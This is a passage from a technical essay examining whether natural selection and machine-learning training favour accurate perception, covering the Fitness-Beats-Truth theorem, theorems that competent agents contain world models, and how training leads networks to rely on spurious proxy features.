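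The last step of the proof is to estimate how often the favourites coincide across all possible payoffs and probabilities. With *n* sensory states, the estimated chance is 2/(*n* − 1). According to the theorem, fitness-only therefore drives out truth with a probability of at least (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1), which is 80% for 11 sensory states and 98% for 101.

This last step is weak. It divides the *n* ways of agreeing by the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of *different* territories, none of which are cases of agreement. With two sensory states, the formula gives an impossible probability of 2. The two choices are also related, because both depend on the same payoffs and probabilities. If each sensory state could come from only one world state, the strategies would always agree, however many sensory states there were. The percentages therefore deserve little weight. The first step is sound, but it is a familiar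 result about decisions and would hold without evolution.

The name "truth strategy" is also misleading. Someone following this strategy who is 90% sure that a mushroom is edible would eat it as if there were no doubt. A sensible person with equally accurate eyesight would leave it alone. Both strategies in the theorem receive the same signals, and fitness-only takes account of more possible states of the world, because it averages over them using the probability of each. So the theorem favours acting on all the probabilities over acting on a best guess, but it doesn't compare accurate senses with inaccurate ones.

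Prakash and colleagues explain that they gave both strategies the same framework so that the two could compete directly. They themselves think it is a mistake to treat perception as inference about the objective world. They think the inference takes place among the organism's own representations, which need not resemble anything outside it. This view may be right, but it would need a different argument.

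### Whether payoffs count as truth

Critics also object that the winners in these models represent something accurately, namely payoffs. In the territory game, the interface perceiver sees one colour when a territory is good and another when it is bad. Its perception tracks the truth in Nozick's sense, because the perceiver would have seen a different colour if a good territory had been bad. The value of a quantity of water to an animal is a fact, and so is whether a caterpillar will poison Ramsey's chicken.

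Hoffman's group answers that a payoff depends not only on the world but also on the organism, its state and what it is trying to do. The same carcass is worth a lot to a hungry lion, less to a full one and nothing to a rabbit. An animal could therefore know every payoff without knowing how the world is arranged. The group's *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (2020) proves that when there are many world states, a payoff function chosen at random almost never preserves structures such as the order of quantities.

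The answer is right that a perceiver can't always tell quantities from payoffs. But even on this answer, the perceiver is accurate about something, so the disagreement is about which facts perception preserves. The proof about random payoff functions is less persuasive, because animals don't face random ones. For example, 50 units of water are worth nearly the same to an animal as 51.

Barton Anderson, a vision scientist, pointed out in 2015 that animals also have to correct their own condition. An animal that perceives only that its salt level is bad can't tell whether to seek salt or avoid it. It needs to know whether the level is too high or too low, which the interface perceiver's colours don't show.

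*Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, by the philosopher Manolo Martínez (2019), offers counterexamples in which signals are useful only in combination. Suppose a shore bird finds food on the upper rocks at high tide and on the lower rocks at low tide, and that each tide and each kind of rock is equally common. The height of a rock alone gives the bird no information about food, and neither does the tide alone, but together they determine where the food is. A sense that signaled only payoffs would have nothing to signal, so the bird's senses have to carry information about the rocks and tides themselves.

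A defender of the interface theory could reply that once the bird has combined the signals, it needs only the verdict "food" or "no food". That is true if the bird only has to find food, but a bird that also has to find a dry place to sleep needs more information.

### One perceptual system with many goals

In 2012, Hoffman and Manish Singh saw no principled reason why perception that serves more goals should be more accurate, but they left the question open until someone had studied detailed models. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) investigated it with simulations in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*.

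Berke and colleagues give the example of a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty pools and whose food lives in fresh ones. If the frog's senses sort pools only into good and bad for eggs, fresh water and very salty water taste the same to it, and it can't find food. It could find food if its sense of taste changed whenever it got hungry. But human perception, at least, doesn't seem to change this way. Two equal lines in a visual illusion still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. Psychologists dispute how general this is, so Berke and colleagues made their argument conditional on perception not changing with goals or knowledge.

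Their simulated animals perceived 11 quantities of a resource as either red or green. Each animal inherited a colour for every quantity and kept it for life. In each of 100 rounds per generation, it received a payoff function, worked out which colour had the higher average payoff, and picked a resource of that colour from those on offer. Animals with higher total payoffs had more offspring, and each inherited colour had a 0.1% chance of switching. The populations had 1,000 members and evolved for 1,500 generations. The payoff functions were smooth curves that both rose and fell, because if a curve had only risen or only fallen, grouping the quantities by payoff would automatically have put them in order.

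Berke and colleagues counted a perceptual system as veridical if all the red quantities lay on one side of all the green ones. Only about 1% of the 2,048 possible colourings meet this condition, so random starting populations and mutations both made veridical systems less likely. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each number of payoff functions. The most common system at the end was veridical in 8% of simulations with one payoff function, 12% with five, most with 200, and 97% with 2,000.

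Many of the randomly drawn payoff functions were nearly alike, so these figures don't show that an animal needs hundreds of goals before accuracy is an advantage. Berke and colleagues ran further simulations in which the animals had just two goals, and varied how much the two payoff curves overlapped. When the curves were almost identical, 10% of simulations ended with a veridical system. The figure rose to 91% when about half the area overlapped, and to 100% when about a tenth did.

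The perception that counts as "veridical" here is coarse, however. With 2,000 payoff functions, 82% of the animals came to see the lowest five or six quantities as one colour and the rest as the other, so they could tell low from high but not 7 from 11. The result also depends on the animals having limited senses. Berke and colleagues expect that an animal able to perceive more dimensions than it has goals could devote a separate interface to each goal.

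### Which distinctions selection preserves

The simulations show a tendency but don't give the exact condition for it. *Between Interface and Truth*, a 2026 preprint by Dalla Riva, proposes one. The model has a set of world states, a range of tasks and a fixed encoding that assigns a percept to each state. A task *f* gives each state *w* a value *f*(*w*), which the animal has to estimate from the percept alone. The animal can interpret the percepts differently for each task, but it can't change the encoding.

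Dalla Riva defines the distance between two states as the average over all tasks of

σ²(*w*₁, *w*₂) = [*f*(*w*₁) − *f*(*w*₂)]²,

with more weight on tasks that the animal meets more often or that matter more to its survival. The tasks *separate* the two states if this average is greater than zero.

Suppose the frog lives among two equally common kinds of pool, one fresh and one very salty, that are equally bad for eggs, so laying eggs does not separate them. Suppose also that the fresh pools contain food worth 8, the salty ones contain none, and the frog looks for food half the time and lays eggs the other half. The average squared difference in the pools' value is then half of 8², or 32, so the pools are separated. If they taste the same to the frog, its best estimate of the food in either is 4. Its squared error is 16 when it feeds and zero when it lays eggs, for an average of 8. A frog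 that could taste the difference would make no error.

The same reasoning applies to any number of states. An encoding's average error is a weighted sum of the distances between states that share a percept. The error is therefore zero if and only if states that share a percept have the same value in every task. Dalla Riva calls such an encoding *ecologically veridical* and argues that selection preserves exactly the distinctions that the tasks require. A new task can add required distinctions but can't remove any. Dalla Riva also proves that in an idealised population, selection leads to the best encoding that mutations can reach.

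An animal may have too few percepts to make every distinction its tasks require. Selection then favours giving the same percept to the states whose confusion harms fitness least. For example, a bird that lives mainly by hunting would distinguish finely between movements but only coarsely between the textures of still objects.

Each side of the debate is right about different conditions. With one task, two states need different percepts only if their payoffs differ, so quantities on opposite sides of a bell-shaped payoff curve can share a percept, as they do for the interface perceiver in the territory game. With several tasks, two states seldom have equal payoffs in all of them, so the perceiver has to keep them distinct. The animals in Berke and colleagues' model had only two percepts for 11 quantities, so they had to merge some. Merging neighbouring quantities reduced payoffs least, because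 neighbours had similar payoffs in most tasks.

Dalla Riva also treats the Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem as the one-task case. This reading fits the interface theory's claim that senses tuned to payoffs do better, but it fits the theorem itself less well, because the theorem compares two ways of using a single encoding.

Dalla Riva also defines "veridical" differently. Berke and colleagues required the colours to respect the order of the quantities, whereas Dalla Riva requires only different percepts for different states. Eleven colours in a scrambled order would satisfy Dalla Riva's definition but not the intent of Berke and colleagues' definition. Dalla Riva's animals also have to estimate values, while animals in the other models only have to choose. An animal that prefers a pool worth 5 to one worth 1 would make the same choice if the better pool were worth 4, so the separation condition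 may require distinctions that never affect what an animal does.

### An example with four states

*When Does Less Information Pay?*, a preprint by Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026), has not been peer reviewed, but it includes an example small enough to check by hand. The world has four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11. An agent sees only which group the state belongs to and has to name one of the state's digits. Each grouping is written as four letters, one for each state in that order, and states with the same letter are in the same group. AABB puts 00 with 01 and 10 with 11, while ABAC puts 00 with 10 and leaves the other two states on their own.

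| Grouping | Information kept | First digit right | Second digit right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AABB | 1 bit | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| ABAC | 1.5 bits | 75% | 100% | 87.5% |
| ABCD | 2 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |

AABB always narrows four possibilities to two, which is 1 bit. ABAC identifies the state half the time (2 bits) and narrows it to two possibilities the other half (1 bit), for an average of 1.5 bits. But it does worse than AABB on the first digit, because it groups 00 with 10, which begin with different digits. The agent can only guess between them, so it gets the first digit right in three states out of four.

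An agent that only has to name the first digit does best by keeping less information, provided it keeps the right bit. When the second digit matters equally, ABAC does better than AABB. AABB merges two pairs of states that differ in one digit, while ABAC merges only one such pair and so has half the average error rate. In Dalla Riva's terms, the questions about the two digits together separate every pair of states, so only ABCD avoids all error.

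These scores assume that the agent picks the best response for each question. If it had to give the same response to a group whichever digit was wanted, all three groupings would average 75%. Even an agent that saw everything would have to give 01 a single answer, which could be right for only one of the two questions. So accurate perception is useful for several goals only if the agent knows which goal it is pursuing.

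A penalty for using information can also reverse the order. ABAC leads AABB by 12.5 percentage points but uses half a bit more information, so AABB becomes the better choice again if the penalty exceeds 25 points per bit. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues treat such penalties as hypothetical, and those in the territory games were not measured in real animals either. Berke and colleagues assumed the same penalty for all colourings, although they suspect that a single threshold would be easier to build than several. Dalla Riva limits the number of percepts without considering a penalty for having more.

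### Learning and changing conditions

The agents in these models have little to learn. Prakash and colleagues assume that organisms know the fitness function, and the animals of Berke and colleagues always know which payoffs apply in each round. Real animals have to learn these things by trial and error, and they sometimes acquire goals that none of their ancestors had. An encoding that preserves only the distinctions needed for past goals may be inadequate for new ones. If two kinds of pool taste the same to a frog, it can't learn by taste that one of them is good for some new purpose.

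The same assumption affects what the models imply about changing environments. Prakash and colleagues argue that their theorem still holds when payoffs change, because both strategies face the same payoffs at any moment. This argument works only if the organisms learn of each change immediately. The limitations that Mark and colleagues listed for their simulation include its constant environment and animals whose perception stayed the same for life. The models also leave out whether a perceiver knows what its actions would change, which is the subject of theorems about goal-directed agents.

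For a trained program, the most important assumption is about which states occur. Dalla Riva gives every world state a nonzero probability, and the average error from confusing two states depends on how common they are. In the frog example, confusing the pools produces an average squared error of 8 when both kinds are equally common. The error falls to about 0.3 if only one pool in a hundred is salty, and to zero if the frog never meets a salty pool.

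A program trained on photographs that show cows only on pasture is in that last position, because none of its training photographs show a cow on a beach. Training it to answer many different questions about the same photographs wouldn't necessarily change this, because it could use the grass instead of the cow to answer each one.

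## Theorems on when good performance requires a world model

The animals in the evolutionary models choose among things they perceive, but their choices don't change what happens next. Most agents also have to allow for the effects of their actions. Several theorems give conditions under which an agent that does this well must have a model of its environment. If such a theorem applied to a real system, good enough performance would show that the system had learned more than useful correlations. How informative that result would be depends on how good the performance has to be and on what counts as a model.

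### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator is anything that acts to keep an outcome steady, such as a controller that heats a room according to the weather. Conant and Ashby measured steadiness by entropy, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as the outcome becomes less predictable. They proved, under several assumptions, that a regulator can reach the lowest possible entropy by responding to each state of the system in one fixed way. For example, the controller might turn the heating to full on cold days, half on mild days and off on hot ones. Conant and Ashby called this kind of mapping from states to responses a model.

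Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, object that the mapping could be trivial, a point they credit to John Wentworth. Suppose a room is so well insulated that a low heater setting keeps it at 20 degrees in any weather. A controller that stays on low is then a perfect regulator, and its constant response would count as a model of the weather. A perfect regulator doesn't have to produce a good outcome either, since a temperature that is always 40 degrees also has zero entropy.

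Even the controller with three settings has very little of what people usually want from a model. Nobody could use its settings to predict tomorrow's weather or the effect of opening a window. The theorem is about how a regulator responds to states, whereas a world model also has to predict the effects of actions.

### Adapting to interventions

Richens and Everitt proved a stronger result about agents that keep making good decisions when their environment changes. They measure an agent's performance by its *regret*, which is the expected payoff of the best possible strategy minus that of the agent's own, so an optimal agent has zero regret. If the best strategy would earn 10 on average and the agent earns 9, its regret is 1.

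Richens and Everitt consider changes called *local interventions*, each of which changes the value of one variable by a fixed rule that ignores all the others. For example, a local intervention might set a thermometer to 15, add 2 to its reading, or flip a switch. They chose these changes because they make sense whatever the causal structure is, whereas a rule that sets *Y* according to *X* would create a circle if *Y* were already a cause of *X*. They also allow mixtures, in which one of several interventions occurs at random.

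Suppose an agent makes the best decision under every mixture of local interventions. The theorem implies that in almost all decision problems, an observer who knows the payoffs and the list of variables can work out a causal model from those decisions. For the variables that influence the payoff, this model shows which affect which, and with what probabilities. If the agent has a small regret, the observer can still recover an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that anyone with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions under these interventions.

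An observer recovers the structure by finding where the agent's best decision switches. For example, a robot mower decides each morning whether to cut a lawn. Cutting dry grass is worth 1, cutting wet grass is worth −1, and staying in the shed is worth 0. The grass is wet 20% of the time when someone has turned the sprinkler off and 90% when someone has turned it on. The mower can't see the lawn, but someone tells it about any intervention. The observer doesn't know the percentages and wants to find out whether the sprinkler affects the grass.

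The observer tells the mower that with probability *q* someone will turn the sprinkler off and leave the grass alone, and that otherwise someone will soak the grass with a hose. With the sprinkler off, mowing is worth 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6, on average. The expected value of mowing is 0.6*q* − (1 − *q*), or 1.6*q* − 1, so the best decision switches from staying in to mowing when *q* reaches 0.625. The observer can find this point by trying different values of *q*. The expected value of mowing must be zero there, so the observer can calculate that mowing is worth 0.375/0.625, or 0.6, when the sprinkler is off. That implies a 20% chance of wet grass with the sprinkler off.

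The observer then repeats this with the sprinkler on, but now the alternative is someone drying the grass. The mower switches at about 0.556, which implies a 90% chance of wet grass. Because the two chances differ, the sprinkler must affect the grass. Richens and Everitt assume there are no causal loops, so the observer can also conclude that wet grass does not turn on the sprinkler.

A mower whose regret could be as high as 0.08 might switch anywhere between 0.575 and 0.675 in the first test. The observer could then conclude only that the grass is wet between 13% and 26% of the time when the sprinkler is off. If turning the sprinkler on raised the chance of wet grass from 20% to just 22%, the observer would miss the effect. An agent with some regret can therefore be ignorant of weak causal relations.

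Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor can't experiment on the patients to learn how risks differ there. To keep judging risks well in this ward and in every other such setting, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A program that replaced the doctor would need the same knowledge.

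The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment variables that determine its payoff. This holds for labelling a photograph but not for driving a car. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to agents that do affect their environment, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proof. The theorem also assumes that no single strategy is best in every environment, since an agent could follow such a strategy without learning anything. The words "almost all" exclude exact coincidences, such as a variable that affects how much the payoff varies but never its average.

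The most demanding assumption is that the agent does well under every mixture of local interventions, including interventions on variables it can't observe. The agent is also assumed to know which intervention has taken place. Richens and Everitt argue that this makes the result more general, because handling unannounced changes requires everything an agent must know to handle announced ones. That is correct, but an agent that isn't told about the changes will often be unable to meet the performance standard. For example, a mower that doesn't know about the hose may go out and cut wet grass, however well it understands sprinklers.

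In the earlier example, where a proxy's link to the label reversed, a system needed only one piece of causal knowledge to cope with the change, but it would need the whole causal model to succeed under every possible change.

### Achieving many goals

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour does not need an internal representation of the world, because an agent can keep looking at the world itself. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) reply with a theorem that agents must contain a world model if they can change their environment and achieve many different goals in it.

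The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent can see the current one. Each action leads from the current state to a new one with a certain *transition probability*. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an estimate of all these probabilities with limited error. This is close to the term's meaning in earlier sections, since anyone who has the estimates can predict what a sequence of actions will do.

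A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a certain state eventually or taking a certain action now. The number of subgoals is the goal's *depth*, *n*. Goals can also offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot must either repair a machine in several steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The agent's *failure rate*, δ, limits how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.1, it must achieve every goal up to depth *n* at least 90% as often as the best agent would. If the best agent could succeed half the time, this one must succeed at least 45% of the time.

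The proof again uses the point at which a choice switches. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door that opens with probability 0.3 and then swings shut. An observer gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways:

- raise its left arm, then push the door ten times and have it open at most *k* times;
- raise its right arm, then push the door ten times and have it open more than *k* times.

The arm the robot raises shows which result it is aiming for. When *k* is 2, the chance of at most two openings is 38%, so the robot should raise its right arm. When *k* is 3, the chance of at most three is 65%, so it should raise its left arm. The observer sees the robot switch at 3, divides 3 by the ten pushes, and estimates that the door opens with probability 0.3. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 would still have to switch at 3, but one with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at 2, 3 or 4.

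Ten pushes correspond to a depth of 21, because the goal includes the raised arm and, for each push, both the push and its result. More pushes allow a more precise estimate. If *P* is the true transition probability, Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For *P* = 0.5, the limits are as follows.

| Goal depth | Pushes | Largest error if δ = 0.1 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
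|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 500 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The error bound of 0.71 is useless, since an estimate of a probability of 0.5 can't be off by more than 0.5. But if an agent succeeds even a tenth as often as possible on goals of depth 1,001, its behavior must reveal a fairly accurate model.

The bound is less informative about rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, then at depth 101 with δ = 0.1 the error can be about 0.005, so the extracted model may give the transition a probability of zero. An agent could meet the theorem's standard without knowing that one of its actions causes a disaster once in a thousand attempts.

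Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent is optimal only for outcomes one step ahead, its choices need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. Suppose two buttons can each open a door, and the agent presses the one more likely to open it at once. An observer learns which button is better, but the chances could be 90% and 80%, or 2% and 1%. If the buttons are equally good, which is the case the proof uses, either choice is optimal and the observer doesn't even learn a ranking.

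Having many different goals therefore doesn't by itself require a world model, because an agent can achieve many one-step goals by knowing only which action is best for each. Berke and colleagues found that having several goals favoured accurate perception, but their animals also needed only to rank the options they perceived. Achieving a goal with many steps can depend on knowing how large a probability is, as it does for the goals involving the door.

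Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random action, with ten agents for each amount. Using goals up to depth 600, they recovered transition probabilities with an average error of 0.155 from the agents with the least training and 0.031 from those with the most. At every level of training, the agents failed some goals completely and so did not meet the theorem's conditions, but the method still worked because they did well on average.

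This is evidence that the method tolerates some failures. But each agent had learned an explicit model from its training data and used it to plan. The experiment shows that an observer can recover such a model from behaviour, but it does not test whether an agent built without a model has acquired one.

The model in this theorem also contains less information than the one in Richens and Everitt's. Suppose each state records whether the sprinkler is on and whether the grass is wet. The transition probabilities give the chance of every combination after each action, but they generally don't reveal whether the sprinkler wets the grass or the wet grass triggers the sprinkler. An agent can pursue new goals without knowing this, since it only has to predict the results of its own actions. But if someone changes the sprinkler's wiring, the agent may need to know which causes the other. Richens and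 colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in the same one.

### Randomness and hidden states

The 2025 proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

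For agents that can randomise, Cifuentes requires a failure rate below one half. Otherwise, a robot could toss a coin to decide which arm to raise and then pursue the corresponding result as well as possible. It would succeed at least half as often as the best robot, whatever the door's probability, and nothing about the door could be inferred from its choices. With a failure rate below one half, the robot has to favour the better arm when one is clearly better. The guarantee is still weaker than for agents that never randomise: for *P* = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 50 pushes, the largest error is about 0.12 instead of 0.07.

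Cifuentes also simplifies the goals, so an agent needs to be competent at far fewer kinds of goal than in the original theorem. In Richens and colleagues' proof, a single goal covers every order in which the door could open, say, three times in ten. Cifuentes needs only a choice between two sequences, such as one opening or several failures in a row. If the door opens with probability 0.3, the chance of three failures in a row is 34%, and the chance of four is 24%. An agent therefore does best to aim for three failures rather than one opening, but one opening rather than four failures. These two choices alone place the probability between about 0.28 and 0.32.

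Cifuentes proves that the theorem still holds when the state is hidden and the agent sees only indirect signs of it, even if every state looks the same and the agent never knows where it is. This is possible because the goals have no time limit. If the robot wanders at random, it will eventually reach the door and push it, and it can keep doing this until it has pushed ten times. It may never know whether it has succeeded, but it only has to make the right choice at the start about which result is more likely.

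Cifuentes acknowledges that these goals don't require moving intelligently around the world, and that the result might not hold if the agent were penalized for taking too long. The goals also refer to the true states, not the agent's observations. If they referred only to observations and every state looked the same, an agent could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities.

This also raises a doubt about the original theorem. The informative part of the robot's behaviour is which arm it raises before setting off. By choosing correctly for every value of *k*, the robot in effect answers a series of questions about how often the door opens, so it is less surprising that an observer can work out the probability from its choices. The theorem is still correct, but its significance depends largely on counting these unusual goals among the things a general agent can do. It would be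 more surprising if the same result followed from competence at ordinary tasks, such as fetching parcels from behind the door.

Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, address hidden states differently. They assume that the environment can return to its starting point, so an observer can recreate a history and test the agent's choices again. If the agent is optimal on a rich enough set of goals, the observer can use those choices to recover a model that predicts what the agent will *observe*. The resets don't have to be exact. Accepting histories that leave the agent in nearly the same state of belief adds only a small error and greatly reduces the number of tests. This approach avoids the odd case of an agent that achieves a goal without being able to tell that it has, but many real situations cannot be restarted.

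### What one policy reveals

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, usually a single one. One can calculate how much its policy reveals about the environment. Suppose an observer knows only the number of states, *N*, and the number of actions, *m*, and considers every set of transition probabilities equally likely. The agent sees the state and maximises its long-run reward, which varies between states.

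In almost every such environment, exactly one policy is best. A policy assigns one of *m* actions to each of *N* states, so there are *mᴺ* possible policies. Swapping the name of the best action in a state with that of another action produces an environment where a different policy is best, so each policy is best in an equal share of environments. An observer who learns the best policy can therefore rule out all but 1/*mᴺ* of the possible environments, which amounts to *N* log₂ *m* bits of information.

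With 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits. Without further restrictions, such an environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so the policy provides on average about a fortieth of a bit for each. An optimal policy for one reward therefore carries some information about the environment, but much less than is needed to predict it accurately. The amount doesn't increase with the agent's time horizon, because the policy still has only one choice per state. In the door example, the observer gets more information by changing the goal and seeing how the agent's choice changes.

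### Extracting a model and using one

Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy encodes a model, and they say explicitly that their theorem does not show that the agent uses the model for planning or anything else.

The difference matters because an agent's policy can encode a model that the agent never uses. Suppose an engineer who knows every transition probability calculates the best action for each goal and situation and prints the answers in a book. A clerk who looks up each action would meet the theorem's conditions. An observer could infer the transition probabilities from the clerk's choices, although the clerk predicts nothing and the book contains no predictions. In the terms Baker and colleagues use for brains and networks, the book carries information about the environment, but not in a format the clerk could readily use to make forecasts.

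One could object that such a book couldn't exist because, according to Cifuentes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth. A real system that could achieve all of them would therefore have to calculate its actions somehow, and a model is an obvious thing to calculate them from. This is a good reason to suspect that a very general agent uses a model, but it isn't part of the theorem. The proofs need only a small set of goals, and the answers for those would fit in a much shorter book.

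Another worry is that the world model might come from the observer's method rather than from the agent. Researchers who train a second program to read a network's internal states face this problem, because the second program may have learned some of what it seems to find. Richens and colleagues' method avoids the problem because its procedure is the same for every environment and its only information about the transition probabilities comes from the agent's choices. However, the method can miss what an agent knows if the agent plans badly. A study of the agent's internal states might find knowledge that its behaviour doesn't reveal.

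It can also be unclear which part of a system holds the knowledge. A person who knew no arithmetic could have compiled an accurate addition table from the taps of the horse Clever Hans, as long as the questioners knew the answers, but the sums would have come from the questioners. Similarly, extracting a model from a program that uses a map or gets help from other programs shows that the whole arrangement contains the information, but not that the program itself does.

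Richens and colleagues show that if an agent acts almost optimally according to its own beliefs, their method for extracting a world model recovers those beliefs, whether or not they are true. An observer who sees only the agent's choices therefore can't tell whether the extracted model is accurate without checking it against the environment or knowing how well the agent performs in it. To find out whether a model guides behaviour, researchers can change the internal states that seem to hold it and see whether the agent then acts as if the world had changed.

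### Whether real systems meet the conditions

The theorems apply to environments that are simpler than most real ones. In the 2025 theorem, the agent must be able to get back from any state to any other, because the proof requires the robot to return to the door for each push. A real robot that falls down the stairs may not be able to return to its earlier states. The transition probabilities must also stay the same forever, so the theorem covers new goals but not the distribution shifts that expose proxies.

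Richens and Everitt's theorem does cover such shifts, but it requires success under all of them. A medical program that has worked well in ten hospitals has succeeded under ten sets of conditions, which may have differed in only a few respects. Richens and Everitt plausibly expect that an agent robust to a smaller set of changes must have learned part of the causal model, but their theorem does not establish which part.

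The theorems are easier to apply in reverse. An agent without an accurate model must do badly on some goal or under some intervention. For instance, suppose a transition has probability 0.5, and the best estimate of it that an observer can extract from the agent is off by more than 0.07. The agent's failure rate must then exceed 0.1 on some goal of depth 101 or less. This limits what a program that relies on proxies can achieve, however its engineers trained it. But nobody may ever set the goal it fails, which might be to have a door open at most 17 times in 50 pushes. A program can therefore be useful for years without a world model, and networks can predict well in familiar conditions without learning the true rules.

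Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. In reinforcement learning, a model-free method trains an agent without having it learn an explicit model. The theorem allows such methods, but it implies that any sufficiently competent general agent, however it was trained, must have the information that a model would contain. Brooks could accept this for agents that pursue long and varied goals and still be right about a robot that only has to avoid walls.

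The theorems also leave open whether training can produce such an agent. Suppose a program learns from records in which a disease and a test result occur together. Even if the records are enough to determine exactly how often each combination occurs, they are not enough to tell, without further assumptions, whether the disease affects the test result or the other way round. Richens and Everitt's theorem then implies that no learning method can guarantee good decisions under all changes to either variable from those records alone. The learner would need a different kind of information, such as data collected after one of the variables had changed, rather than more of the same records.

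## Why training settles on proxies

Most networks learn from records of this kind. An engineer chooses a *loss*, a number that is higher for worse answers, and the training program adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over the training examples. Researchers call this *empirical risk minimisation*.

A network's average loss depends only on its answers and on how often each combination of input and label occurs. Every network therefore has the same average loss in two worlds with the same frequencies, even if their causal structures differ. This is why a network that detects pasture can score as well as one that detects cows.

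Sometimes a model needs a proxy to reach the lowest average loss. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) mentions a program for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the photographs didn't show, in which case the best predictor on those photographs has to use the ink. But the ink won't be there if the program is used before a doctor has examined the patient.

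Language models can pick up crude regularities in their training data. In an experiment in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025), option C was the correct answer to 75% of the multiple-choice training questions. About 70% of the trained model's wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% of the original model's.

A network's reliance on a proxy is easy to explain when the proxy adds information, as in the earlier example where the cause agreed with the label 75% of the time and the proxy 90%. It is harder to explain why networks rely on the background when an animal's shape is already enough to identify it.

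### A proxy beside a perfect cause

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) analyses a very simple case of this. The label *y* is 1 or −1. The causal feature always equals *y*. The proxy is always 3 or −3, and its sign matches that of *y* in 95% of examples. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and predicts the sign of the total.

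An example's *margin*, *m*, is that total multiplied by *y*, so it is positive when the answer is right. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−*m*)), and each example pulls on the weights with a strength of 1/(1 + e^*m*). When both weights are zero, every example pulls with strength ½. The average pulls on the causal weight and the proxy's weight are then in the ratio 1 to 2.7, because 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 3 = 2.7.

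The learning rate sets the size of each step. If it is 0.1, the first step makes the causal weight 0.05 and the proxy's weight 0.135. When the features disagree, the proxy contributes 0.405 in the wrong direction and the cause only 0.05 in the right one. The rule therefore gets all of these examples wrong, although using the cause alone would have given it a perfect score. The table shows what happens if training continues.

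| Steps | Causal weight | Proxy's weight | Proxy's weight ÷ causal weight | Answers when the features disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.135 | 2.7 | Wrong |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 2.2 | Wrong |
| 100 | 1.06 | 0.74 | 0.70 | Wrong |
| 1,000 | 3.56 | 0.51 | 0.14 | Right |
| 1,000,000 | 10.68 | 0.49 | 0.05 | Right |

The examples in which the features agree soon have large margins and contribute little to the gradient, while the misclassified 5% continue to contribute heavily. After about 230 steps, the rule classifies every example correctly. The proxy's weight then settles near (ln 19)/6, or 0.49, where the two groups' contributions to its gradient cancel. The causal weight keeps growing, but only logarithmically with the number of steps, because each example's contribution shrinks as its margin grows. The proxy's share of the weights therefore falls toward zero very slowly. Even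 after a million steps, a proxy reading of 30 with the wrong sign would produce a wrong answer.

The proxy's size matters as much as its reliability. If it had size 1, its weight after the first step would be 0.9 times the causal weight, and the rule would be right from the start. If the larger proxy were right in every training example, its weight would stay at three times the causal weight however long training lasted, because no example would lower it relative to the causal weight.

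### Skews in the data

Nagarajan and colleagues call this slow correction the effect of a *statistical skew*. They prove that the proxy's influence relative to the cause's shrinks in proportion to 1/ln *t* over training time *t*, and that it shrinks more slowly when the correlation is stronger. To test the effect in neural networks, they made two copies of each image, one with a proxy that matched the label and one with a proxy that contradicted it. They then repeated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Networks trained on this collection were more easily misled by changes in the proxy than networks trained on equal numbers of both.

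A *geometric skew* is worse, because even unlimited training doesn't remove its effect. When a straight boundary can separate the classes, this kind of training approaches the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. In the two-weight case, those weights are 1 for the cause and 0 for the proxy. Nagarajan and colleagues found that in real image collections the required weights grow with the number of examples, probably because a larger collection contains harder ones. The proxy is right in most examples, so those examples tend to include the hardest cases.

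Suppose the causal feature has a strength of 0.5 in the hardest majority example and 2 in every minority example. The proxy has size 1 and points to the right answer in the majority but the wrong one in the minority. A rule that uses only the cause needs a weight of 2 to reach a margin of 1 in the hardest example. Weights of 0.8 for the cause and 0.6 for the proxy also reach that margin in both groups, since 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 1 and 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 = 1. Their combined size, √(0.8² + 0.6²), is 1, half that of the cause-only rule, so training moves toward them. If the proxy then reverses in an example this hard, the margin falls to 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the answer is wrong.

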